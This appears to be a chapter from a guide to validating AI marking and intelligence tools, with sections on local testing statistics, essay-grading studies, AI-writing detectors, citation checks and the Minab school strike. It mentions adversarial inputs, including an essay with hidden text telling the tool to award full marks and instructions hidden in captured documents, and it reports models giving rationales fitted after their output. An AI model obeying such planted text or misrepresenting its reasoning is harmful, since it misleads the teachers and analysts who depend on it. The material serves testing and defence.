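| Claim | What she finds | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| The essay blames British and French self-interest | True, in the first paragraph | Keeps it and notes the paragraph |
| It cites the pact and the lack of an oil embargo | True, in the second and third paragraphs | Keeps it |
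| It mentions the Suez Canal | False; the canal appears nowhere | Strikes it out |
| It misdates the pact to 1936 | The student wrote 1935, but the typed copy says 1936 | Strikes it out and corrects the copy |
| It considers no other cause | False; the fourth paragraph explains how America's absence weakened sanctions | Strikes it out and reconsiders the band |
| The conclusion is repetitive | True, but the mark scheme gives no marks for this | Uses it as advice only |
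| The essay belongs at the top of the lower band | A judgement that depends on the other claims | Applies the mark scheme herself |

The essay explains two causes, the second rather briefly, so the marker gives it 13 instead of the chatbot's 12. She bases her mark on the essay's paragraphs and the wording of the mark scheme. Her reasons hold whether the chatbot missed the fourth paragraph or produced its mark for some other reason and then generated a rationale to fit.

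A teacher can check a model's rationale more easily if she asks for it one criterion at a time, before any mark, with a short quotation from the script for each claim. She can then search the script for each quotation, and a missing one is a reason to doubt the rationale. When a quotation is real, she still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

The chatbot's list omits a serious error. The student also wrote that Italy had left the League before the invasion, but Italy did not leave until 1937. A teacher who only checked the chatbot's claims would miss this. She has to read the whole essay, preferably before she sees the rationale, because a persuasive explanation can influence what she notices.

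An intelligence analyst can split an assessment in the same way. "Trucks arrive at night" and "the site resembles earlier depots" each need a report or an image to support them. She can also ask the model for the strongest case that the warehouse is civilian. That case is generated text too, so she has to check it just as carefully, but it may point her to a delivery record or a tenant that the first assessment left out.

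## Testing the tool on cases with known answers

A school can check a chatbot's marking without seeing how it arrives at a mark, by having it mark essays that the school's own teachers have already marked and comparing the results. This is called local validation, which means testing a tool on the institution's own cases where the right answer is known or an expert has given a judgement. It needs no access to the model's internals and little more than a spreadsheet. The main requirement is time. Two examiners who each mark 200 scripts at ten minutes a script spend about 67 hours between them.

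Test results from a supplier or another school are a poor substitute for a school's own. Williamson concludes that current evidence doesn't support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, and asks for evidence about the particular qualification, its candidates and its types of question. She also writes that agreement with human marks is not enough, and studies have found that AI marking works better for some demographic groups than for others.

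### How to run a local test

1. Decide what staff will use the tool for and which errors would do the most harm. A tool that only picks out marks for a second look can afford more mistakes than one that proposes the marks.
2. Collect cases that people have judged without seeing the tool's output. If possible, have two people judge each case separately, because the gap between them shows how much disagreement is normal.
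3. Add borderline and unusual cases, and count them separately. These might include scripts one mark below a grade boundary, a bad scan, an argument the mark scheme didn't foresee, and an essay with hidden text telling the tool to award full marks.
4. Use about a fifth of the cases to try out prompts and keep the rest for the final test. If staff try 30 prompts on the same scripts and report the best result, part of what they report is luck.
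5. Run each case about five times, each time in a new conversation, with the product and settings that staff will really use.
6. Compare the tool's errors between groups of students. Comparing the marks themselves is less useful, because one group may have written better essays.
7. Change one feature of a case at a time and see whether the output changes.
8. Keep a fixed set of cases, and run it again after every update and at regular intervals in between, since suppliers do not announce every change.

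A staff section can follow the same steps with old intelligence reports, provided someone later found out what was true. The cases need care before anyone uploads them, because students have rights over their work and classified reports can only go into a system cleared to hold them.

### How much a test result can prove

Suppose the tool gives the same grade as the examiners on 180 of 200 scripts, or 90%. Another 200 scripts would probably give a slightly different figure, so the result needs a range. If p is the share of agreements and n the number of scripts, a common formula for the 95% interval is

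[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a tool gets 180 out of 200 test cases right, its true accuracy is probably between about 85% and 93%. A department might reasonably accept that for a tool that only double-checks its markers.

But suppose 20 of those scripts lay close to a grade boundary, and the tool agreed with the examiners on only 12 of them, or 60%, with an interval from about 39% to 78%. The tool could be wrong on most borderline scripts or on fewer than a quarter, and 20 scripts are too few to establish which. None of this is visible in the overall figure of 90%, because the other 180 scripts were easier.

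A test without any errors also proves less than it seems to. If a tool's true error rate were 5%, the chance of 60 correct results in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. So 60 cases without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below about 5%. The rule of thumb is

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of error-free cases

An institution needs about 3,000 consecutive error-free cases to support a claim that the tool errs less than once in 1,000 cases. A pilot with 100 scripts is therefore too small to support a supplier's promise of 99.9% accuracy.

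Comparisons between groups need even more cases. Suppose the tool's marks, measured against the examiners' marks, average one mark lower for 40 students who write in a non-standard dialect than for 160 other students. If the tool's errors typically vary by about 3 marks, the 95% interval for that gap is roughly zero to 2 marks, so the school cannot rule out chance as the explanation. With four times as many scripts in each group, the interval would be about 0.5 to 1.5 marks.

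All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. A school learns less from ten essays by one student, or 50 answers to one question, than from the same number of unrelated scripts.

### What OpRaise found at three universities

OpRaise, a project led from Cambridge, ran a test of this kind on 761 psychology assignments that students had submitted for their degrees. *AI in University Assessment* (OpRaise, May 2026) gives the headline results, and *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) gives the full analysis. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked every assignment without seeing any marked examples. For each model, the team used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best of 27 prompts, then compared the AI marks with the universities' own marks on the other 608.

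The table uses a weighted average of the three models' marks. Its third column shows, for comparison, how often a marker would have matched the examiners by giving every essay an upper second, the class for marks in the 60s.

| University | AI and examiners chose the same degree class | Match from giving everyone an upper second | Average gap between AI and human mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 53% | 5.2 |
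| Nottingham | 53% | About 50%, from a smaller sample | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 36% | 8.3 |

At Manchester Metropolitan, the AI marks matched the examiners' classes no more often than giving every essay the same mark would have. They did contain some information, because they ranked the essays in an order partly similar to the examiners'. The rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for an unrelated one, was 0.39 at Manchester Metropolitan and 0.68 at Cambridge. In published studies of similar work, correlations between human markers range from 0.47 to 0.93, so the Cambridge result is respectable.

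All three models pulled marks towards the middle. For essays that examiners marked between 60 and 64, the AI marks were on average only 1.7 points too low. Essays that examiners marked below 50 got 11.6 points too many, and first-class essays got 11.9 too few. When examiners put two essays ten points apart, the models typically put them about three points apart.

The human marks may account for some of this pull. The examiner who gave an essay 75 may have been generous, and a second examiner would on average give it a little less. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, avoided this problem by sorting English essays by one trained marker's score and comparing the AI marks with another's. The pull towards the middle remained in two of the four sets of essays, but was absent from the third and reversed in the fourth. OpRaise could not make this check because it had only one agreed mark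 per essay. Even so, human inconsistency is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 12 points. If two examiners' marks correlate at 0.7 and the average is 63, an essay that one of them marks at 75 would get about 71 from the other.

OpRaise's May report also found that the models gave higher marks for length, complex sentences and a wide vocabulary, though these features had little connection with human marks. In the later analysis by Corsi and colleagues, however, longer and more information-dense essays got higher marks from examiners too, but sentence complexity predicted only the AI marks. Measurable features of the language, together with the university, accounted for 38.5% of the variation in the combined AI marks and 11.1% of the variation in the human ones. These correlations don't prove that a student could raise her mark by writing longer sentences.

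In the full analysis, the mix of grades explains only about an eighth of the gap in the models' marking accuracy between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. Researchers had initially suspected the range of grades, which was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*. But the models marked Manchester Metropolitan's essays less accurately even within the same degree class. The cause could lie in the assignments, the students' writing or the examiners. It may also matter that all the Cambridge essays came from invigilated exams and all the Manchester Metropolitan essays were coursework, but the study can't isolate the effect of that difference.

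The essays came from 125 volunteers in one subject, and models have changed since the team ran the test in March 2026. A department should therefore not reject a new tool based on these figures, just as Manchester Metropolitan would have been wrong to adopt one based on Cambridge's figures.

### Prompts and second opinions that did not help

In the same study, giving the models the university's full marking criteria helped none of them and increased Gemini's average error by more than a point. A warning that AI markers tend to bunch marks in the middle did not help either. The best prompt for a model at one university was often mediocre at another.

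Simply adding 3.9 points to each of Claude's marks worked better, reducing its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. Stretching the marks to restore their natural spread increased the average error again, because it also enlarged the mistakes.

Asking a second model to check the first is less useful than asking a second examiner. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the essays, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. They also agreed with one another most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were least accurate. If a lecturer gets a mark of 61 from one chatbot and 62 from another, both chatbots may have made the same error.

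Results elsewhere vary enough to support testing locally. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* describes a study of 50 bioscience essays in which two versions of ChatGPT also marked weak essays too high and strong ones too low. But they were usually too generous on average, while OpRaise's models were too harsh. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that the models' errors often fell within the range of disagreement between human graders, although all but one of the models leaned consistently towards generosity or harshness. The two Gemini models were too harsh on 9th-grade essays but not on 12th-grade ones.

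*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) reports more favourable results. On two computer science exams, the human graders differed from each other by an average of about 2.8 and 5.2 points. Five models differed from each grader by only about 2.4 and 4.2 points with one marking method, but several of them did no better than a human grader with another.

### What No More Marking's AI judges reward

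No More Marking, a British company, starts by comparing pieces of writing instead of marking them. A judge chooses the better of two pieces, and a statistical model turns thousands of such choices into a scale. The company now uses language models as judges alongside teachers, and No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* recommends 90% AI and 10% human judging. One of its assessments covered about 70,000 pieces of writing.

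*The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) reports that the AI judges agree with human judges on 82–83% of pairs, while two humans agree on about 85%. A coin toss would agree half the time, so the AI judges achieve about 65% of the possible improvement over chance, and a second human about 70%. The AI scores also rose with pupils' age along the curve that earlier research predicts. Christodoulou read the largest disagreements and found that most came from a teacher pressing the wrong button or struggling with bad handwriting.

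No More Marking sells this service, so a buyer should want the same results from someone who doesn't. In the company's favour, its *Superintelligent judges* had earlier called language models "easily misled and self-contradictory", which suggests it doesn't publish only good news.

The agreement figure does not show why the AI judges choose as they do. Christodoulou and Wheadon point out that an AI could be very consistent while measuring only length. Christodoulou says she can't find any way to trick the judges into giving an undeserved top mark, but that is one expert's experience, and the article lists attempts to game the system as future work. According to the article, the AI judges also perform less well on writing unlike their training data. Including human judgements is a sensible safeguard, because it puts every piece in front of a person twice.

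The result is compatible with OpRaise's because the tasks differ. Choosing the better of two children's stories is not the same as giving a degree essay 58 or 68, and a judge who only compares cannot default to a middle mark. Comparisons might work well for a school that wants a rank order, but people there would still have to decide where on the scale each grade begins.

### Padding an essay without adding content

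If longer work gets higher marks, the tool may be rewarding length, or good students may write more. A counterfactual test can separate these explanations by changing only the length. It needs no special software, unlike the attribution methods that suppliers offer.

A teacher might take 40 marked essays and add about 150 words to each, restating points the student has already made. A colleague confirms that the longer versions deserve the same marks. The tool then marks both versions of each essay five times, and the teacher averages the runs and subtracts the original's mark from the padded one's. Suppose the padded essays gain 1.4 marks on average, and the gains vary with a standard deviation of 2.5. The 95% interval is roughly

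1.4 ± 2 × 2.5 ÷ √40 = 1.4 ± 0.8

or 0.6 to 2.2 marks. The mark scheme gives nothing for repetition, so the tool is rewarding padding.

She should also make a change that ought to lower the mark. Deleting the fourth paragraph of the League of Nations essay removes the student's second cause, which should drop the essay into the lower band. If the mark stays at 13, it would not be reassuring that padding has no effect on the mark, because content may have no effect either.

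In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) ran a padding test on 545 short answers about workplace and personal skills. Their scoring system uses language models to identify relevant features and a readable formula to turn those features into a score from 1 to 5.

| What the researchers added | Average length in words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 | 3.11 |
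| A restatement of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 |
| A second copy of the whole answer | 107 | 2.82 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66 | 3.28 |

Restating the scenario had no real effect. Copying the answer lowered the score, although in an earlier study the researchers cite, it had raised another system's scores by almost a full point on a six-point scale. The stock sentence raised the score slightly, which matters to an exam board because students can memorise one. Random spelling mistakes made little difference until they affected about a third of the characters. Both researchers work for the company that built the system. The system was trained on more than 26,000 human-scored answers, so a chatbot with a mark scheme pasted into it may behave differently.

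General-purpose models also differ in whether they favour longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested AI judges on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was a longer version of the other that elaborated more but added no new facts. Three judges tended to prefer the longer version, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. The test used general answers rather than student essays, but a school can repeat it on its own essays in an afternoon.

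The same method works for dialect. If examiners share the tool's prejudice against a dialect, comparing its marks with theirs will not reveal the prejudice, but having the tool mark the same essay in dialect and in standard English will. An intelligence officer can test the warehouse assessment by changing the name of the district and leaving every reported fact alone. If the assessment changes from "probably" to "unlikely", the tool was relying on the name. Counterfactual tests can only detect reliance on details that somebody thought to change.

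### Repeated runs and new versions

Running the same case several times shows how much the output varies by chance. In the OpRaise study, each model marked 165 of the essays five times at a temperature of zero. Gemini and Claude almost always gave an essay the same mark. GPT-5.4's marks varied by less than a point on average, but this changed the degree class at least once for about 13% of the essays. Ordinary chat windows usually run at a higher temperature, so staff should expect more variation and measure it in the product they use.

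Averaging several runs makes a mark steadier but no more accurate. If an essay deserves 60 and the tool gives 66, 67 and 66, the average is still about six marks too high. In Sunkavalli's audit of 12 models on 2,377 essays, one or two runs were enough for a reproducible score. But on three of four sets of English essays, even the best model disagreed with a trained marker more than a second trained marker did.

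Variation in written assessments is harder to count. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues gave language models a fictional military crisis and compared their free-text recommendations. Repeated answers differed in meaning, not only in wording. An analyst can roughly check for this by hand by running the same reports through the tool five times, listing the main judgements in each summary, and noting which ones appear every time. A judgement that appears in only two of the five needs to be checked more closely against the reports.

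Updating a tool to a new version can change marks far more than rerunning the same version does. Sunkavalli found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score of the same Brazilian exam essays by 133 points out of 1,000. All five version changes that Sunkavalli audited shifted the scores. A school that updated its tool between two year groups could have mistaken the drop for a sharp decline in its teaching.

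Re-marking the same 20 essays was usually enough to catch four of the five shifts, because comparing each essay's new mark with its earlier one removes the differences between essays. Catching the smallest shift, of 19 points, took about 100 essays. One of the models became unavailable during the study, and an institution that loses its model has to repeat the whole validation on the replacement.

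A fixed set of essays with human marks can also help correct a consistently harsh tool, but only partly. With a pass mark of 600, 56 of every 100 essays passed on their human score but failed under the harshest of the cheaper models. After a correction based on 100 marked essays, that fell to 10 in every 100, but another 16 now passed despite failing on their human score, so more than a quarter of the results were still wrong. The human scores came from practice-essay websites rather than official examiners, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but they are still far too high to let such a tool decide who passes.

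### AI-writing detectors and base rates

A detector estimates whether an AI wrote a text. Universities use detectors in decisions that can end a student's course. Suppliers usually advertise an accuracy figure, but a misconduct panel needs to know how likely a flagged student is to be guilty, which that figure does not measure.

Suppose an AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and the detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the 900 that students wrote themselves.

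| | AI wrote it | Student wrote it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 18 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 882 | 892 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 108 flagged students, 18 are innocent, or one in six. In general, if b is the share of essays an AI wrote, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

share of flagged students who are innocent = f(1 − b) ÷ [ f(1 − b) + d × b ]

Where cheating is rare, a larger share of the same detector's accusations are wrong. If an AI wrote 20 of 1,000 essays, the detector catches 18 of them and wrongly flags about 20 of the other 980, so more than half of the accused are innocent. A panel therefore needs an estimate of how common cheating is, and nobody has a good one. It is also unclear what should count as cheating. Corsi and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of UK undergraduates had used generative AI in preparing assessed work,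 but much of that use may have been permitted.

An average false-alarm rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 100 of the 900 honest students write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of them but only 1% of the other 800. The total is again 18 false alarms, an average of 2%, but 10 of the 18 fall on the second-language writers, who make up only a ninth of the honest students.

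In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. OpenAI's detector, released in January 2023, caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. The company withdrew it after six months.

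Detectors have improved since. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. The best, Pangram, had error rates close to zero, even on short texts and on texts that other software had rewritten to sound human. It was also the only one that could keep false alarms at or below 0.5% without missing much more AI writing. At 0.5%, with the other numbers in the first example unchanged, four or five of about 95 flagged students would still be innocent. These figures are over a year old, and the models and the tools for disguising their text keep changing.

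A university can measure the detector's false-alarm rate on its own students' essays from before November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, because no chatbot wrote them. Second-language writers should be well represented in the sample. If the detector flags none of 150 essays, its false-alarm rate is probably below 2%. To measure how often it catches AI-written text, the university can have current models answer its own questions and ask staff to edit some of the answers.

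Even a well-tested detector only gives a panel a reason to ask questions. To get facts that the student can respond to, the panel can look at drafts and version history or talk to the student about the essay.

### Why military tools are harder to test

An exam board can usually get a second expert to mark a script, but an intelligence section may never learn whether a warehouse held munitions, either because nobody inspects the site or because an air strike may have destroyed the evidence. The cases with known answers are also a biased sample, because forces tend to investigate sites that somebody already suspected. A tool can therefore do well on those cases and still miss munitions at other sites.

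Past operations have known answers, but a language model may have been trained on accounts of the famous ones. Changing the names and dates helps, although a distinctive battle may still be recognisable. Lesser-known cases from a force's own archive are better, if the system is cleared to hold them.

Test conditions may also differ from those of the operation. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental missile-recognition system that had learned from images taken at one angle. With images from another sensor at a steeper angle, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, although it appeared to be right 90% of the time. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Project Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Neither system writes text, but a summarising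 tool tested on tidy English reports could fail in a similar way on hurried messages full of slang.

Students may try to fool a marking tool, but an enemy has far more reason to try, and more resources. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre recounts a test in which engineers spent six days training a detection system on US Marines walking around. On the seventh day, all eight Marines who tried to reach it undetected succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. An enemy might similarly try to fool a generative tool with a planted report or instructions hidden in a captured document. A red team, a group that plays the enemy, can try such tricks beforehand, but passing its test shows only that the tool resists the tricks the team thought of.

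Published tests of planning software are rare and hard to interpret. In 2025 the US Air Force reported on DASH 2, an experiment in which software and human teams proposed courses of action for about 20 problems. Of one algorithm's options, 97% were rated viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human teams' options. The software produced thousands of options, but they all addressed the same 20 or so problems, so the test was much smaller than the number of options suggests. Expert ratings also don't show whether a plan would work against an enemy.

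The analyst with 40,000 intercepted messages can at least test what her tool leaves out. Suppose it selects 400 messages as important. She reads a random 300 of the remaining 39,600 and finds nothing that matters. By the rule of thumb, up to 1% of those 39,600 could still matter, which is 396 messages, nearly as many as the tool selected. To bring that limit down to about 40, she would have to read a random 3,000 without finding one that matters.

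She can also ask colleagues to plant messages of known importance among the rest before the tool runs. If it finds 45 of 60, it catches about 75% of messages like those, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. The colleagues should base the planted messages on real intercepts, including vague and misspelled ones, because a message that plainly mentions an ambush is easier to find than most real enemy messages.

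## Tracing an output to its sources

Tests on known cases show how often a tool is right, but the person who signs a mark or an assessment usually has to defend a single output. She can do this without knowing how the model computed it if she can show the evidence that supports it. A teacher looks for the sentence in the essay that a comment is based on, and an analyst looks for the report that supports a claim. Both are tracing provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from, when, and how it was altered. In the hypothetical warehouse case, this check would have stopped the staff officer within minutes, because no report mentioned the trucks.

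### How a tool finds and cites documents

A chatbot that writes from memory can invent a reference, because an author, a title and a year are only likely next words. Many newer products reduce this risk through retrieval: they search for documents first and then write an answer based on them. A typical system works like this:

1. Before anyone asks a question, the software cuts the documents into passages, often a few hundred words long, and converts each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its subject.
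2. It converts the user's question in the same way and looks for the passages with the most similar numbers. If q is the list for the question and d the list for a passage, a common measure is similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|), which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.
3. It copies the closest passages, perhaps five or ten, into the prompt, gives each a label, and tells the model to cite the labels.
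4. The model writes the answer token by token, including the labels, and the software turns the labels into links.

The formula in the second step does not account for truth or age. A 2013 report that a site is a naval base and a 2025 report that it is a school may match the question "What is at this site?" equally well. Some products let the user filter by date, which helps if the dates are right. Splitting the documents into passages can also separate a finding from the warning two paragraphs below it. In the last step, the model may add something it learned in training, or cite one passage for a claim that came from another.

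A link is still more useful than a self-explanation, because the user can open it and see whether it is wrong.

### Three checks on a citation

Suppose a university committee asks a chatbot whether students should type their exams. The chatbot answers that typing raises marks, and cites a journal article and two news stories.

The committee's secretary first checks whether the sources exist. A working link may lead to a different article from the one the chatbot named, so she compares the title, author and date, and finds that all three sources are real.

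Then she checks whether the sources support the claim. She reads the relevant passage in the article and the paragraphs around it. The chatbot's sentence is too strong, because the researchers found that students who typed wrote longer answers but their marks rose in only one of four subjects.

Finally, she checks whether the sources are current and independent. The article is from 2009, when many students typed less than they do now. The news stories are recent, but both describe the 2009 article, so the committee has one old study rather than three sources. An intelligence analyst has the same problem when ten reports repeat what one informant said.

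The date of a source can also differ from the date of the observation it reports. A report written yesterday may repeat an observation from ten years ago, and only the older date shows whether the claim is still likely to be true.

A 2025 study suggests that these checks are worthwhile. In *AI Search Has A Citation Problem*, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, although the team had chosen excerpts that a Google search could trace. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 gave web addresses that led to error pages.

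In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Kevin Wu and colleagues checked whether the sources cited by seven models supported their answers to 800 medical questions. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, its sources failed to support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess about 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news and found serious sourcing problems in 31%.

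These studies measured different things, and suppliers have since replaced most of the products, so none of the figures is a reliable estimate for a tool on sale today. A department can estimate its own tool's rate by checking whether a sample of citations support the claims they are attached to. At two minutes per citation, one person can check 50 in under two hours. If 42 of them support their claims, the estimated rate is 84%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 92%. Even at a rate of 95%, an answer with 20 cited claims would contain one unsupported claim on average.

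### Tying each criterion to a passage

In marking, the main source is the student's work, and the quotations a teacher requests for each criterion serve as citations. The table shows how she might check them in an invented geography report on whether a river flows faster downstream.

| Criterion | Passage the tool cites | What the teacher finds |
|---|---|---|
| States a hypothesis that fieldwork can test | "The river will get faster at each site", page 1 | The passage is there and meets the criterion |
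| Describes the method well enough to repeat | "Time a float over ten metres, three times", page 2 | The sentence comes from the printed task sheet, which was in the scan. The student never gives a distance, so she does not meet the criterion |
| Draws a conclusion that the data support | "My results prove the hypothesis", page 5 | The passage is there, but her own figures show that the third site was slower than the second. She partly meets the criterion |
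| Discusses the limits of the data | None found | The scan cut off a handwritten note about heavy rain before the last measurement. She meets the criterion |

The teacher found the borrowed sentence and the missing note by going back to the paper. If the student appeals, the teacher can point to page 5 and the figures that contradict it.

In a handwritten script, she has to find each quotation by eye. This takes half a minute for each of the four criteria, which adds up to two minutes a script, or four hours for a year group of 120.

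Tracing an output to its sources suits some marking criteria better than others. No single sentence shows that an essay has a clear structure, though a teacher can cite the two paragraphs where the argument changes direction. If the tool reports "none found" for a criterion, she can confirm this only by reading the whole essay.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, also counts at least 157 dead. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed.

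The US Department of Defense opened an inquiry in March but had not published it by 23 October. Anyone can check some of what follows, but other parts therefore rely on what officials told reporters, mostly anonymously.

The history of the site is public. Satellite images show that the school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. The New York Times (2026) examined images in which the watchtowers near the building were gone, the school had three public entrances, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The school also had its own website, which Reuters found and Military Times mentions.

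There is strong public evidence that the United States carried out the strike. A video that The New York Times verified shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. The UN mission concluded that two cruise missiles from a US airstrike hit the school, and it found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. The mission is not a court, and a conviction would need stronger proof than reasonable grounds. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters that ran the campaign, testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

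### How a false record survived the review

Officials who described the inquiry's preliminary findings to The New York Times in March said CENTCOM officers drew up the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which labelled the school building as a military target. People who spoke to the Washington Post disagreed about the details. In the Post's report, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), one person said the building was on the list as a factory, and another knew only of an arms depot in the same area.

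The DIA's database gives every potential target a number and assigns an agency to keep its record up to date. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, the system dates from the 1980s, it still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. In 2019 an analyst recorded in a digital tool that the Minab site had changed, but the tool was not connected to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting its record.

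The reviewers were also short of time just before the war. The New Indian Express, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the collapse of negotiations left planners only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. CNN's sources said analysts first updated the records of mobile targets and the most threatening sites, and left fixed sites for later. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, including the record for the IRGC site beside the school.

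Some people saw that the records were old. "It was obviously old info," one source told CNN, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). CNN reported in July that the target system displayed warnings to re-verify outdated records, and that senior commanders disregarded them to save time. The warnings required a senior officer's approval before a target could go on the list, according to Antena 3's *CNN*, a Romanian summary of the report.

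CENTCOM could have caught the error in other ways. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out. CENTCOM also had a team that assessed risks to civilians, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one, and Bloomberg's sources said nobody from the team looked at the site.

The people who did look at it included intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Bloomberg's sources said confidence that the site was military stayed high at every stage. A lawyer who assumes a building belongs to the IRGC can carefully assess whether striking it is legal and still approve an attack on a school.

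A review is much weaker when the reviewers share a premise. Suppose each of five reviewers checks a target against separate evidence and misses a false classification 30% of the time. All five will miss it in 0.3⁵ of cases, or about one in 400. If all five instead rely only on the same database entry, they will miss it every time the entry is wrong. The file will have five signatures in both cases, so a reviewer who wants to add something should record what she looked at that the others did not.

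### The reported role of Maven and Claude

Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, an image-recognition programme. A Pentagon official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* said the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets in Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Bloomberg's sources said the school's site was among the targets Maven recommended for the first day.

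Anthropic's Claude runs inside the US version of Maven, but accounts of its work differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor, says that it scans and summarises relevant documents. The New York Times says that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Military Times says that the model ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. None of these reports quotes anything that Claude wrote about the school, so readers cannot tell whether it played any part in targeting the school.

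None of them says that software ordered the strike either. Cooper said in March that people always make the final decision about what to hit. Even if that is true, a person can make that decision based on a false record, so his statement is of little help to investigators looking into Minab.

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blame the people who compiled and checked the target lists. They said the site had probably been on a list for years, so Maven did not have to discover it. Reviewers would normally look at such a target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images if something seemed odd. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have turned up the school. The information was public, but there is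 no evidence that anyone set Maven or Claude to search for it.

Bloomberg gives AI a larger share of the blame. Its sources, who were involved in the internal review, said that some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much and that some expected it to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story published in The Straits Times, lists over-reliance on AI as a contributing cause alongside flawed intelligence and old imagery.

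Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is responsible neither for the underlying data nor for finding defects in it. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but its denial is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because staff may have relied on Maven for a check that Palantir never agreed to provide. A buyer can prevent that misunderstanding by asking, before using such a tool, whether it checks the age and consistency of the data or only displays the data.

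The accounts also agree, more than their headlines suggest, that people created the false record and failed to correct it. Nobody has shown that a model invented anything. It is harder to judge how much Maven contributed. Bloomberg's sources probably knew more about the inquiry than the former officials who spoke in March, but officials under investigation may find it convenient to blame software. The published inquiry could settle this if it included the saved outputs and the times people reviewed them.

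### What a faithful explanation would have missed

Suppose Maven had accurately explained that it ranked the site highly because the database listed it as an IRGC facility near other naval targets. A feature attribution method might also have correctly credited most of the score to the IRGC label. A commander who read either explanation would have become more confident in the target because the reasoning was sound, even though the database record was false.

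Questions about the sources would have led to other evidence. Such questions include when someone last observed the building and whether anything apart from the database shows that it is military. A recent satellite image showed a playground and the school had a public website, either of which might have stopped the strike.

They might not have, because CNN's report suggests that commanders knew some records were outdated and went ahead. A date helps only if somebody has the time to act on it and the authority to remove the target. A stricter rule would keep any fixed target off the list until an analyst had compared its record with a recent image. But the force would then attack fewer targets on the first day, and some of those it left alone might be missile sites.

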